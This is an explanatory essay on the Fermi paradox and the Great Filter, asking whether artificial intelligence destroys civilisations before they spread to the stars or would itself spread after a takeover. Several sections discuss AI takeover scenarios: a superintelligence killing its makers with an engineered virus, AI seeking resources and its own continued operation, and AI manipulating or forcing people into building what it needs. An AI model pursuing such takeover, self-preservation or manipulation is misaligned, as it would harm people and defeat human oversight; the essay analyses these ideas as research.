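# Artificial intelligence, self-replicating machines and the Great Filter

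## The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many chances for intelligent life in an old galaxy and the absence of any sign of it. The Milky Way holds about 100 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old, so a civilisation elsewhere could have begun a billion years or more before ours. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gave that name to whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter on a given planet leads to life that spreads between the stars. Some researchers now suspect that artificial intelligence is a large part of the filter, because civilisations build it and it destroys them. Others answer that an AI able to replace its makers would spread in their place, which would make the lack of any sign of intelligent life elsewhere harder to explain.

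The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos, most likely in the summer of 1950, but never published on the subject. Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, later gathered letters from the three colleagues at the table. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi running through the chances of Earth-like planets, of life and of high technology, and concluding that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. York was much less sure how Fermi explained their absence, recalling that he may have said that interstellar flight is impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations die too soon. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, concludes from these letters that Fermi doubted only the feasibility of travel and saw nothing paradoxical. That reading relies on the remarks York told Jones to discount,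 and Gray's quotation from York begins just after the sentence about many visits. Gray's account of who made the argument is better supported. The astrophysicist Michael Hart first published it in 1975, and the phrase "Fermi's paradox" followed in 1977.

### No signals, and no arrivals

People use "Fermi paradox" for two different observations. One is that radio astronomers have heard no signals from other civilisations. The other is that nobody from elsewhere has settled the Earth or visibly rebuilt the solar system, the nearby stars or other galaxies. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) use "Fermi paradox" only for the missing visitors and "Great Silence" for the missing signals, and complain that the two are often confused. Hanson, however, uses "Great Silence" for the missing colonists.

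The lack of signals is weak evidence. According to Gray's tally, based on surveys from around 2000, astronomers had searched only 0.3 gigahertz of the radio spectrum across much of the sky, and 2 gigahertz for 800 targeted stars, out of the 1 to 10 gigahertz window available to telescopes on the ground. Most surveys watched each spot for only minutes and would have missed a transmitter that is usually off. Mills and colleagues report that most people who search for signals do not find their lack of success puzzling.

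The lack of arrivals is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on catching a transmission at the right moment. If advanced colonists had taken over the Earth, we would know. Hanson adds that we would also notice if they had reworked most of the asteroid belt, though we could miss small colonies there, and that nobody has dismantled Jupiter. Astronomers explain the behaviour of stars and galaxies very well with the physics of lifeless matter, and other galaxies look much like our own.

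Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, based his argument solely on the observation that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now, which he called "Fact A". He reasoned that if such beings existed in our galaxy, they would eventually have explored and colonised it, as people have explored and colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. He also considered four other explanations for their absence: interstellar travel may be infeasible, extraterrestrials may have chosen not to come, they may have set out too recently to have reached us, or they may have come and left.

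Hart thought interstellar travel was feasible and estimated that crossing the galaxy would take under two million years. He argued that this also rules out the idea that extraterrestrials are still on their way. The galaxy is about 5,000 times older than that, so for nobody to have reached us yet, the first spacefaring species would have had to appear less than two million years before us, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

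Hart's reply to explanations from choice or character has lasted longest. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet around Vega cared only for spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC. They might have lost interest in it one or two thousand years later. Even if they never changed, we could infer nothing from their habits about the inhabitants of other systems. Such an explanation works only if it holds for every civilisation at all times after it becomes capable of space travel. Hart applied the same test to self-destruction in nuclear war, which may have ended one or two civilisations but hardly every one of 10,000, and the test applies unchanged to AI.

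Gray objects that Hart's conclusion rests on several unproven assumptions: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that they would settle the Earth, and that they would stay for millions or billions of years. This is a fair objection to Hart's confidence that we are alone. It does much less to settle why there are no extraterrestrials on Earth, which Hart calls Fact A, because if any of the assumptions is false, that would explain their absence.

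### Hanson's steps

Hart was chiefly interested in whether extraterrestrials exist. Hanson took the same observation and drew a conclusion about the human future. He laid out a path from dead matter to life that visibly fills the universe, and said that the list was incomplete:

1. the right star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single-celled life
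4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. the present human stage
9. a "colonization explosion", in which settlers move outward from star to star and then from galaxy to galaxy

Each of the nine steps has some chance of success, given that the one before it has succeeded. The product of these chances is the probability that a given star system completes all nine steps. Multiplying that by the number of systems gives the number of explosions we should expect to see. Hanson's one data point is that we see none. The observable universe has something like 10²² stars, so the product cannot be much more than 1 in 10²². (Counting only the Milky Way, which allows for slower colonists, the limit is about 1 in 10¹¹.) At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, or several must be quite improbable. This combined improbability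 is the Great Filter. The early filter is the part before a civilisation reaches our present stage, and the late filter is the part after.

The empty sky limits how often all the steps can succeed together, so the easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects. Suppose steps 1 to 8 succeed at one star in 10²⁰. Then step 9 can succeed one time in a hundred and the sky will still look empty. But if life and intelligence are fairly easy, and one star in a million produces a civilisation like ours, then step 9, which we are about to attempt, can succeed no more than once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

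Hanson pointed out that biologists had plausible accounts of each evolutionary step, and technological optimists had plausible accounts of how our descendants would reach the stars. Together, these accounts predict a universe full of visible life, which we don't see, so at least one of them is wrong. He guessed that most of the filter lies in the biology. He showed that a large enough filter could come from eleven hurdles: about nine difficult evolutionary steps, the need for the right sort of planet, and the need for humanity to get through its near future. If each hurdle lets through one candidate in a hundred, 1 in 10²² gets through them all.

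We can't identify the difficult steps by how long each took on Earth. Hanson explained why with the example of a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the burglar nearly always fails. In the rare cases when all five open within the hour, the last three take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, and the 100-hour lock looks no harder than the 10-hour lock. Similarly, we can only look back from a planet where every step succeeded, so a step that took a few hundred million years here might almost never happen elsewhere.

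Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any such steps. The origin of complex cells, for example, may look unique because rival lineages died out and left no trace, or because the first success crowded out all later ones. The long waits may reflect how slowly the Earth's atmosphere changed. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the older model. They also say the Great Filter depends on that model, which seems wrong, because Hanson infers the filter from the empty sky and uses the evolutionary steps only to suggest where it might lie. If Mills and colleagues are right to doubt the steps and Hanson's inference is sound, more of the filter lies ahead of us.

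### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) hoped that probes to Mars would find no sign of life. He reasoned that if life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the improbable step. Finding bacteria would therefore be bad news. Finding a fossil of something like a vertebrate would be far worse, because it would rule out nearly all of the evolutionary steps as the filter and leave few places for it except in our future.

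Rocks can carry microbes between neighbouring planets, so any life on Mars may not have begun independently of life on Earth. Hanson had already noted that if life began on one planet and travelled to the other, we would know little more than before. We do not yet know whether Mars ever had life. In June 2026, Gohd (2026) reported in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* that the Perseverance rover had made hundreds of separate detections of complex carbon in two mudstones in Jezero Crater. Inyama (2026) explained in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that the carbon could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and that only samples brought back to Earth can show which.

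Bostrom argues that we cannot infer from life on Earth that life arises easily. Every observer, in a crowded universe or a nearly empty one, lives on a planet where intelligence arose, so our own existence is not evidence of which kind of universe this is. Some philosophers and statisticians dispute this reasoning. A second origin of life on Mars would be evidence that life arises easily, because we could exist without it.

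Bostrom also argued that a late filter must stop virtually every advanced civilisation, so a danger could be likely to destroy us and still not qualify. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do not qualify, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Nor does a collapse that sets a civilisation back a thousand years, since a species with a billion years to develop could collapse a thousand times and still have arrived here long ago. He thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always ruins those that discover it. He listed superintelligence with destructive goals as a possible catastrophe, along with nuclear war, engineered disease and permanent totalitarian rule, but did not single it out.

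### The Drake equation, and what its last term measures

Much of the writing on AI and the Fermi paradox uses an older tool. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake had to set the agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for radio signals from other civilisations. He listed the things one would need to know, and then, as Drake (2010) recalls, noticed that they could be multiplied together:

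N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals we could detect.
- R is the number of suitable stars that form each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets, in each such system, with conditions fit for life.
- fl is the fraction of those planets where life appears.
- fi is the fraction of living planets where intelligence evolves.
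- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology we could detect.
- L is the average time, in years, for which they remain detectable.

The factors before L give a rate, the number of new detectable civilisations per year. The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* compares the calculation to finding how many students attend a university by multiplying the number who enrol each year by the four years they stay. The result leaves out everyone who has graduated. N likewise counts only the civilisations that are detectable now, and does not directly measure how many there have ever been. The count includes our own, as Baak and Snoek (2026) insist in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*.

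The number of civilisations that have ever existed can be far larger than the number transmitting today. Participants at the Green Bank meeting guessed that one new civilisation appears each year, and Drake later favoured 10,000 years for L, which gives 10,000 civilisations today. If that rate had held for 10 billion years, 10 billion civilisations would have existed. If L is only 100 years, 100 are transmitting today, but the total is still 10 billion. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, shows that N can fall below one. If a civilisation appears every 10 million years and lasts for 2 million, N is 0.2, and each civilisation finds the galaxy empty although many existed before it.

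In *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, Frank and Sullivan (2015) dropped the lifetime term, L, from the Drake equation and replaced the yearly rate of star formation with the total number of stars, so that the equation counts every technological species that has ever arisen. They found that ours is probably not the first in the Milky Way if a planet in the habitable zone, where water can stay liquid, has a better than one in 60 billion chance of producing one, but nobody knows whether the chance is that high.

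A small L is therefore a good explanation for the lack of signals but a poor one for the lack of arrivals. If civilisations stop transmitting after a century or two, few will be transmitting at any moment, and our telescopes will probably detect nothing. But L is an average. Among 10 billion civilisations, a handful that lasted much longer than average could have filled the galaxy, and their settlements would not disappear when other civilisations died out. Hart's test therefore also applies to the astronomer Michael Garrett's argument that AI keeps L short.

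L is also a poor guide to whether a civilisation has died out. Prantzos points out that it measures how long a civilisation is detectable, which people often mistake for its whole lifetime. A species could stop broadcasting and live on for a million years, or its machines could keep broadcasting for a million years after it went extinct.

### Three things "AI is the filter" can mean

The claim that AI is the Great Filter can refer to three different events, and writers switch between them. The discussion forum LessWrong's summary of the Great Filter lists "surviving the creation of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad abilities of a person) as a possible late step. That step concerns whether the makers of AGI survive, while Hanson's ninth step concerns whether anything spreads.

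An AI takeover might kill every member of the species that built the AI, but the AI systems would remain, along with the factories and rockets. Hanson's list of likely colonists already included machine intelligences that copy themselves, and they count as life in his sense. If they spread, the civilisation has passed the filter, and a distant astronomer would see the same thing as if its makers had survived. Bostrom's term for such disasters, "existential catastrophe", can obscure this because it covers the destruction of a species whether or not its machines go on to fill the galaxy.

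**Technological activity ends.** In this case the machines stop as well, perhaps because they depended on people for repairs or because both sides perished in a war. Signals cease and the period L ends, though *Starry Messages* (2010) notes that abandoned structures might remain visible for much longer. This can produce a filter only if it happens before anyone has settled other systems and technological activity never resumes. Hanson observed that the Drake equation treats a lost civilisation as lost for good. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) disputes that assumption because another species may develop technology after the first has gone, as long as animals survive on the planet.

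**Spreading never happens.** This is the only one of the three events that satisfies Hanson's definition. A civilisation could live contentedly for a billion years under a government, human or artificial, that forbids settlement of other stars, and it would still fail at step 9, as would one that destroyed itself. Hanson considered both a permanent ban on colonisation and self-destruction when he estimated our chances.

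Nearly every dispute about AI and the Fermi paradox depends on the difference between a civilisation dying out and its machines failing to spread into space. People who fear that AI will kill us may well be right. To show that AI is the Great Filter, they must also explain why the machines would fail to leave home in practically every civilisation that built them.

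## The view that AI destroys civilisations before they spread

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that technical civilisations arise regularly in the Milky Way and that each invents AI and then superintelligence (AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every kind of thinking). He argues that almost all of these civilisations collapse after only 100 to 200 years, before they can settle a second planet.

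AI could ruin its makers before it becomes superintelligent. Rival groups would use it as a weapon and let it make military decisions faster than any commander could check them, and a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended. Garrett's example is a global thermonuclear war, which would destroy both the machines and the species that built them. A civilisation that survived this period would face superintelligence. A superintelligence would no longer need its makers and might treat them as a nuisance because they use up energy and space. It could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because he thinks a superintelligence would gain little from a slow and frail biological partner.

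Garrett thinks these dangers would be less severe for a species living on several planets, so it matters a great deal whether superintelligence or space settlement comes first. Progress in AI depends mostly on computation and data, and AI can help to improve itself. Space travel is limited by energy, materials and the effects of space on the human body. Garrett thought that superintelligence might be a few decades away, and that a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take many decades or even centuries. He notes the irony that AI is likely to be a key tool for establishing one. He doesn't expect regulation to provide enough time, because some countries will bend the rules and the technology will advance faster than the rules do. He thinks every civilisation will probably misjudge AI in the same way.

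### One or two civilisations at a time

The figure of 100 to 200 years is Garrett's rough judgement of how this race ends, and he does not derive it from a model. He puts it into the Drake equation as L, the average time for which a civilisation remains detectable. He combines the other factors into two numbers:

- The rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets and the number of habitable planets per system come to about 0.1 a year.
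- The chances that life, intelligence and technology appear on such a planet come to about 0.1. Garrett calls this highly optimistic and says that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller.

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

N is 1 if L is 100 years and 2 if L is 200 years, counting our own civilisation. Large radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at a time, so they would very probably miss a single other civilisation in the galaxy.

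This calculation shows that a short L is compatible with radio silence, but it gives us little reason to believe that L is short. We would also hear nothing if civilisations rarely arose, as the biologists argue. If life, intelligence and technology were together a million times rarer than Garrett assumes, each civilisation could broadcast for 100 million years and there would still be only about one in the galaxy at a time.

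Garrett has since told a different story with the same numbers. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaced L with the length of time for which our instruments could detect a civilisation's technology. If technology improves exponentially, that time is

τ = ln(Kmax / Kmin) / α

where α is the yearly growth rate, and Kmin and Kmax are the least and most advanced levels of technology that we could detect. He assumes that Kmax is a million times Kmin, which makes the logarithm about 14. A civilisation whose technology doubles every five years has an α of 0.14, so we could detect it for about 100 years. Multiplying by 0.01 again gives one detectable civilisation. This time, however, the others have not died. They have moved on to technology that we cannot recognise, and he offers this as an alternative to self-destruction. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, puts the window at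 20 years or less for civilisations driven by superintelligence, though he accepts that very large structures and their waste heat could remain visible for much longer. Since extinction and rapid progress lead to the same N, the lack of radio signals cannot tell us which of them happened.

### AI as a second species

Mark Bailey reached a similar conclusion by elimination in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023). Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University in the United States, was writing for intelligence officers about which dangers they should put first. He set natural disasters aside, citing a study that put the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. He thought climate change was slow enough for a technological species to respond. Nuclear weapons require rare expertise, and humanity has lived with them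 for decades. AI, by contrast, is spreading quickly, and its developers do not fully understand it.

Bailey compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet. Modern humans once shared the Earth with Neanderthals, who are now extinct. He uses two of Bostrom's ideas to explain why AI might be a similar danger to humans. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so we cannot expect a very intelligent machine to share our values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make steel would both benefit from staying in operation and acquiring more resources, and either could come into conflict with people who need the same resources.

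Bailey's argument by elimination is weaker than the comparison. He dismisses the idea that life or intelligence is extremely rare because, he argues, we should expect the Earth to be a typical planet of its kind. But if Bostrom is right about observers, our existence is no evidence that the Earth is typical.

Instrumental convergence also counts against Bailey's conclusion, because an AI that gathers resources has a reason to seek them beyond its home planet. Bailey accepts this, and suggests that the filter might be an AI from another civilisation that is now moving through the cosmos and exterminating any biological rivals that reveal themselves. In that case machine life is already spreading, and we would still have to explain why we see no trace of it.

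### AI and space settlement in late 2026

Garrett's premise about timing looks sound, at least for Earth. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up coming from AI itself.

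Such forecasts change considerably. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their group's AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By April, however, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, but also that there are many sceptics.

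Progress in space is far behind progress in AI. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, notes that we have crewed stations in orbit, robotic probes, and prototypes that make supplies from lunar and Martian materials, but nothing off the Earth that can repair or copy itself without deliveries from home. Ivliev guesses that self-extending industry in space is 50 to 200 years away, so superintelligence will probably come first even if the AI forecasts are wrong by two or three decades. The dates also fit Garrett's estimate that L is 100 to 200 years. He counts from about 1930, when the era of powerful radio and television broadcasts began, which gives a range of 2030 to 2130.

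The Earth is only one case, though. A species on a small planet with a habitable neighbour might settle that neighbour before building powerful computers, and Garrett's argument works only if this is extremely rare.

AI could also bring industry to space sooner. Ivliev recounts that SpaceX unveiled a data-centre satellite in June 2026, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them, and that it eventually hopes to manufacture on the Moon. These are only ambitions so far, but they suggest that machines could establish themselves in space before people do. Garrett is interested in settlement as a way to protect AI's biological makers. For the Great Filter, the order of events matters much less, because an AI that outlived its makers would have millions of years to build rockets, even if it started with none.

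### How many civilisations would have to fail

Garrett calculates only the number of civilisations that exist today, but we can also use his rate to estimate how many have ever existed. At 0.01 a year, a new civilisation appears every century, which makes 100 million over 10 billion years. The earliest stars had little of the material that rocky planets need, and intelligence took more than 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, so it may be fairer to count only the last 5 billion years. That still gives 50 million, whatever the value of L.

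If one civilisation in a million had left behind machines that spread, there would have been 50 to 100 separate expansions. For the expected number to be no more than one, at least 99.999998 per cent of civilisations must fail to leave such machines. Even at that rate, if their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeded is about 63 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance that none did, the success rate must be no higher than about one in a billion, or one in two billion if there were 100 million civilisations.

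An average lifetime of 200 years does not rule out exceptions, either. Suppose that every civilisation lasts 100 years, except for one in ten million that lasts a billion years. The average is still only 200 years, which is within Garrett's range. Yet 5 to 10 of the long-lived civilisations would have existed, each lasting 500 times as long as Hart thought it would take to cross the galaxy.

Garrett partly recognises the difficulty. He writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He then treats the absence of any civilisation visibly spanning many stars as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. This absence does support some kind of filter, but it counts against one of his two routes to disaster, in which a superintelligence kills its makers and carries on without them. His conclusion refers to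 the end of both the biological and the machine civilisation, but he explains the machines' end only in his account of war.

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a commentary on Garrett's paper, raises the same problem. A window of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilisations, but we should also be able to notice the machines that replaced them, and we have not noticed any. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it comes after a civilisation develops self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves at their destinations. The probes would continue without the civilisation that launched them.

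If AI is only one part of the filter, it needs to destroy a much smaller share of civilisations. The table uses Garrett's figure of 0.1 habitable planets a year over 10 billion years and varies the chance that he calls optimistic.

| Chance that a habitable planet produces a technical civilisation | Civilisations so far | Success rate that gives one expansion on average | Detectable now if L is 200 years |
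|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (Garrett) | 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00002 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.0000002 |

In the bottom row, AI has to stop only nine in ten civilisations, which someone pessimistic about AI could easily believe. But biological steps then account for nearly all of the filtering. The galaxy would usually be silent even if each civilisation broadcast for 100 million years, so we would not need AI to explain the silence.

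### What could stop the machines as well

The failure rate could be close to 100 per cent if something about AI makes failure inevitable. In that case, 100 million failures would be no more surprising than 100 million dropped stones all falling to the ground, and the calculation that assumes independent chances would not apply. But the cause would have to stop the machines as well as their makers, and it could not depend much on politics, engineering or luck, which would differ from one civilisation to the next.

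Garrett describes war more fully than any other cause. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and two colleagues studied whether an AI could exterminate humanity. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. He estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

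The survivors' descendants could then build AI again, and some machines might get away the next time. Like the collapses that Bostrom ruled out as filters, such a war would only delay expansion. Other species may have deadlier weapons than ours, or live on a single small continent where one war could kill them all. War could well account for a large share of lost civilisations. To account for practically all of them, it would have to leave no survivors or be endlessly repeated almost everywhere.

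An AI might also kill its makers before it could manage without them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, proposed a way to tell when that danger has passed. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would need robots to keep the power stations running, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build places to house them. Present AI systems cannot do this, so if one of them killed everybody, it would soon lose power and stop.

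In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long this dependence will last. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He points out that robots still handle objects clumsily and need frequent repairs, and that much of the knowledge needed to keep a chip factory running exists only in its workers' heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks still there.

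If Lee is right about robots and Lifland and colleagues are right about AI research, there could be half a century in which an AI might be able to kill us but not to keep running without us. Extinction in those years would leave no working machines, so it would count towards the Great Filter.

This explanation is weak because it requires an AI that is capable enough to exterminate a species but fails to see, or does not care, that it depends on that species. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. One is the ability to carry on without human support, because hunting down the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. An AI that had already taken control would have no need to hurry. In a reply to Vermeer, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that humans who had lost control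 would probably never regain it, which would give the AI billions of years to carry out its plans. Cotra notes that an AI might manipulate or force people into building what it needs. Some AIs might be indifferent to their own survival, and some people might use one as a doomsday weapon, but it is hard to see why this would happen almost every time.

Lee's doubts would support this view more if machines could never learn to maintain themselves, because that limit would apply to every civilisation. He gives such a limit a 10 to 20 per cent chance. But he also says that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way around it, perhaps after decades of work on a different kind of technology. A delay of decades would make no difference in a galaxy that is billions of years old.

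In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes instead that intelligent species die out because they stop having enough children. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan projects that humanity will shrink to 10,000 people by 3002 if the figure settles at 1.35, or by 2434 if it settles at 0.6, which Dougan gives as South Korea's current level. Dougan expects other intelligent species to follow the same course once they have escaped their predators, reduced infant deaths, invented contraception and become rich enough to prefer to spend their time in other ways.

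Machines could do the work of the missing people, and Dougan asks why we don't see them colonising the galaxy. Dougan proposes that machines never become conscious, remain tools, and stop working when the last of their makers dies. The evidence Dougan gives that they never become conscious is that we see no machines colonising the galaxy, so the argument is circular. Machines also wouldn't need to be conscious to spread. A probe with instructions to mine an asteroid and build another probe could go on doing so after its makers had died.

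A slow decline would also leave far more time to build such a probe than a sudden war would. Ivliev's longest estimate for self-extending industry in space is about 2226, two centuries before Dougan's earliest date for a population of 10,000. A shrinking and ageing population would have good reason to want machines that maintain themselves, because it would have fewer people to maintain them. The decline would also have to include every group within the species and never reverse. Any community that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population, and its descendants could make the population grow again. Dougan allows that the population might shrink and then recover, but finds no evidence that it would. If Garrett's optimistic rate is right, Dougan's explanation requires that practically nobody in 50 to 100 million dying civilisations ever built a self-replicating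 probe and left it running.

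## The view that a takeover AI would spread, and so cannot be the filter

Robin Hanson made the main objection to AI as the Great Filter in a blog post. He argued that we must allow a substantial chance that some disaster will stop us from making visible use of the vast resources around us, but added that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An AI that had defeated its makers could use the same resources for its own ends, and a distant astronomer would notice its activity as easily as its makers'.

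The remark prompted Gregory Lewis to write *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* for LessWrong in 2012. UFAI, or "unfriendly AI", is AI whose goals conflict with human flourishing. Lewis later reposted the piece on his own site as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). He pointed out that the filter is whatever prevents expanding, lasting life, and that an unfriendly AI spreading between the stars would be such life.

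Lewis recommended earlier work by Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts. In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010), Grace described two kinds of catastrophe that could ruin us but cannot account for any of the filter. The first kind is so large that it would have destroyed us too if it had happened to an earlier civilisation, such as a breakdown of space itself. The second kind destroys people, or much of what they value, but does not prevent space colonisation. Grace put superintelligent AI in this group because it would presumably be better than humans at colonising space. She also included repressive totalitarian states, which might treat their subjects terribly but still build starships.

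### The argument step by step

The full argument, with the assumptions that Hanson's remark leaves out, goes like this:

1. To take lasting control of a civilisation, an AI must be very competent. It has to outmanoeuvre its makers and then run an industrial economy without them.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy.
3. An AI that has taken control will therefore spread to other star systems.
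4. If AI systems had long been spreading in our part of the universe, we would see their work, or they would have taken over the solar system before people evolved.
5. We see no such work, and nobody has taken over the solar system.
6. AI takeovers have therefore been extremely rare, and they cannot be what has kept the galaxy empty.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to rule out AI takeover as the filter, since a civilisation whose machines spread has passed it by definition. Grace's argument about catastrophes that still allow expansion to the stars requires only these premises. Premises 4 and 5, which concern the empty sky, support the further claim that such takeovers have hardly ever happened.

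Some commenters on Lewis's post attacked premise 4. One compared it to saying that giant asteroids can't be the filter because we have never seen one wipe us out. If an AI had reached the Earth, nobody would be here to report it. This is a fair point about the Earth, but we could still see an AI spreading elsewhere. Suppose an AI 100 million light years away began to spread at half the speed of light. Its light would reach us after 100 million years and its machines after 200 million, so observers on Earth could watch it coming for 100 million years. Only machines travelling at very nearly the speed of light would arrive with almost no warning.

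Lewis drew a stronger conclusion from the argument. He held that the more confident someone is that "the Great Filter lies ahead", the less confident they should be that "unfriendly AI is a major danger to us", and vice versa. For example, Garrett's optimistic rate implies that at least 50 million civilisations have reached our stage in the Milky Way. If one in ten of them had lost control to an AI that spread, there would have been five million expansions. Anyone who thinks the danger is one in ten must suppose that only about ten civilisations got this far, and even then should expect one expansion. In that case, nearly all of the filter is behind us.

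The conflict disappears for someone who already thinks life or intelligence is rare. Lewis gives the example of a planet with one chance in a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) of producing intelligent life, which then has only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. AI would be a grave danger in such a universe, but the sky would be empty anyway. So Lewis goes too far when he concludes that the silence is substantial evidence for attributing less of our total risk to AI. The silence supports that conclusion only to the extent that we expect civilisations like ours to be common.

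*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another post from the same community, makes this mistake more plainly. It argues that, unless we are unique, something must limit our growth before we become visible across space, and that this limit can't be AI that consumes resources without end. It concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the usual accounts of AI catastrophe. Most of this reassurance depends on assuming that we are not unique, but we may well be, or close to it, among the civilisations whose light has had time to reach us.

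Grace reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If AI will leave Earth and transform the reachable universe, then our star is about to pass the whole filter, and nobody in roughly the region whose light has reached us can have come this far before. The filter's enormous size is some evidence that part of it lies ahead of us, and therefore against such an AI. Grace thinks the case is much stronger under the self-indication assumption (the "SIA" of her title), the disputed rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. The rule favours the hypothesis that civilisations at our stage usually fail to produce spreading AI, because our region could then contain many such civilisations instead of only one.

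Grace's title is stronger than this reasoning supports. The argument counts against any large expansion from Earth, including, as she accepts, peaceful colonisation by humans, but it does not count against an AI that kills us and does not spread.

### Whether it matters who is in control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which by then worked mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, replied to Lewis that nobody there had ever thought unfriendly AI explained the filter. He had already written on Hanson's blog about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. He argued that this makes the filter more puzzling, whether or not the AI is friendly, because it gives civilisations another way to reach the stars, and we ought to have seen one of them use it. He did not think this was much of an argument against an intelligence explosion,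 because the filter is very puzzling even without one. He suspected, and hoped, that some unrecognised difficulty makes civilisations rare.

Yudkowsky also complained that critics seemed to assume anyone afraid of AI must want it to be the filter, and then treated the failure of that idea as a defeat for those people. When another commenter asked who had ever held the view that AI is the filter, the person who had raised it could not name anyone. A third commenter pointed to the futurist George Dvorsky and to a Wikipedia list of possible explanations. Bostrom had listed superintelligence as a candidate in 2008, and Garrett and Bailey have since argued for the view at length.

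Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, took the matter further in another LessWrong discussion. He listed five ways to explain the empty sky:

- Very few civilisations arise.
- Interstellar travel is impossible.
- Some civilisations have spread, but they keep out of sight and make others do the same.
- Civilisations reliably destroy themselves before they can spread.
- Civilisations reliably choose not to spread.

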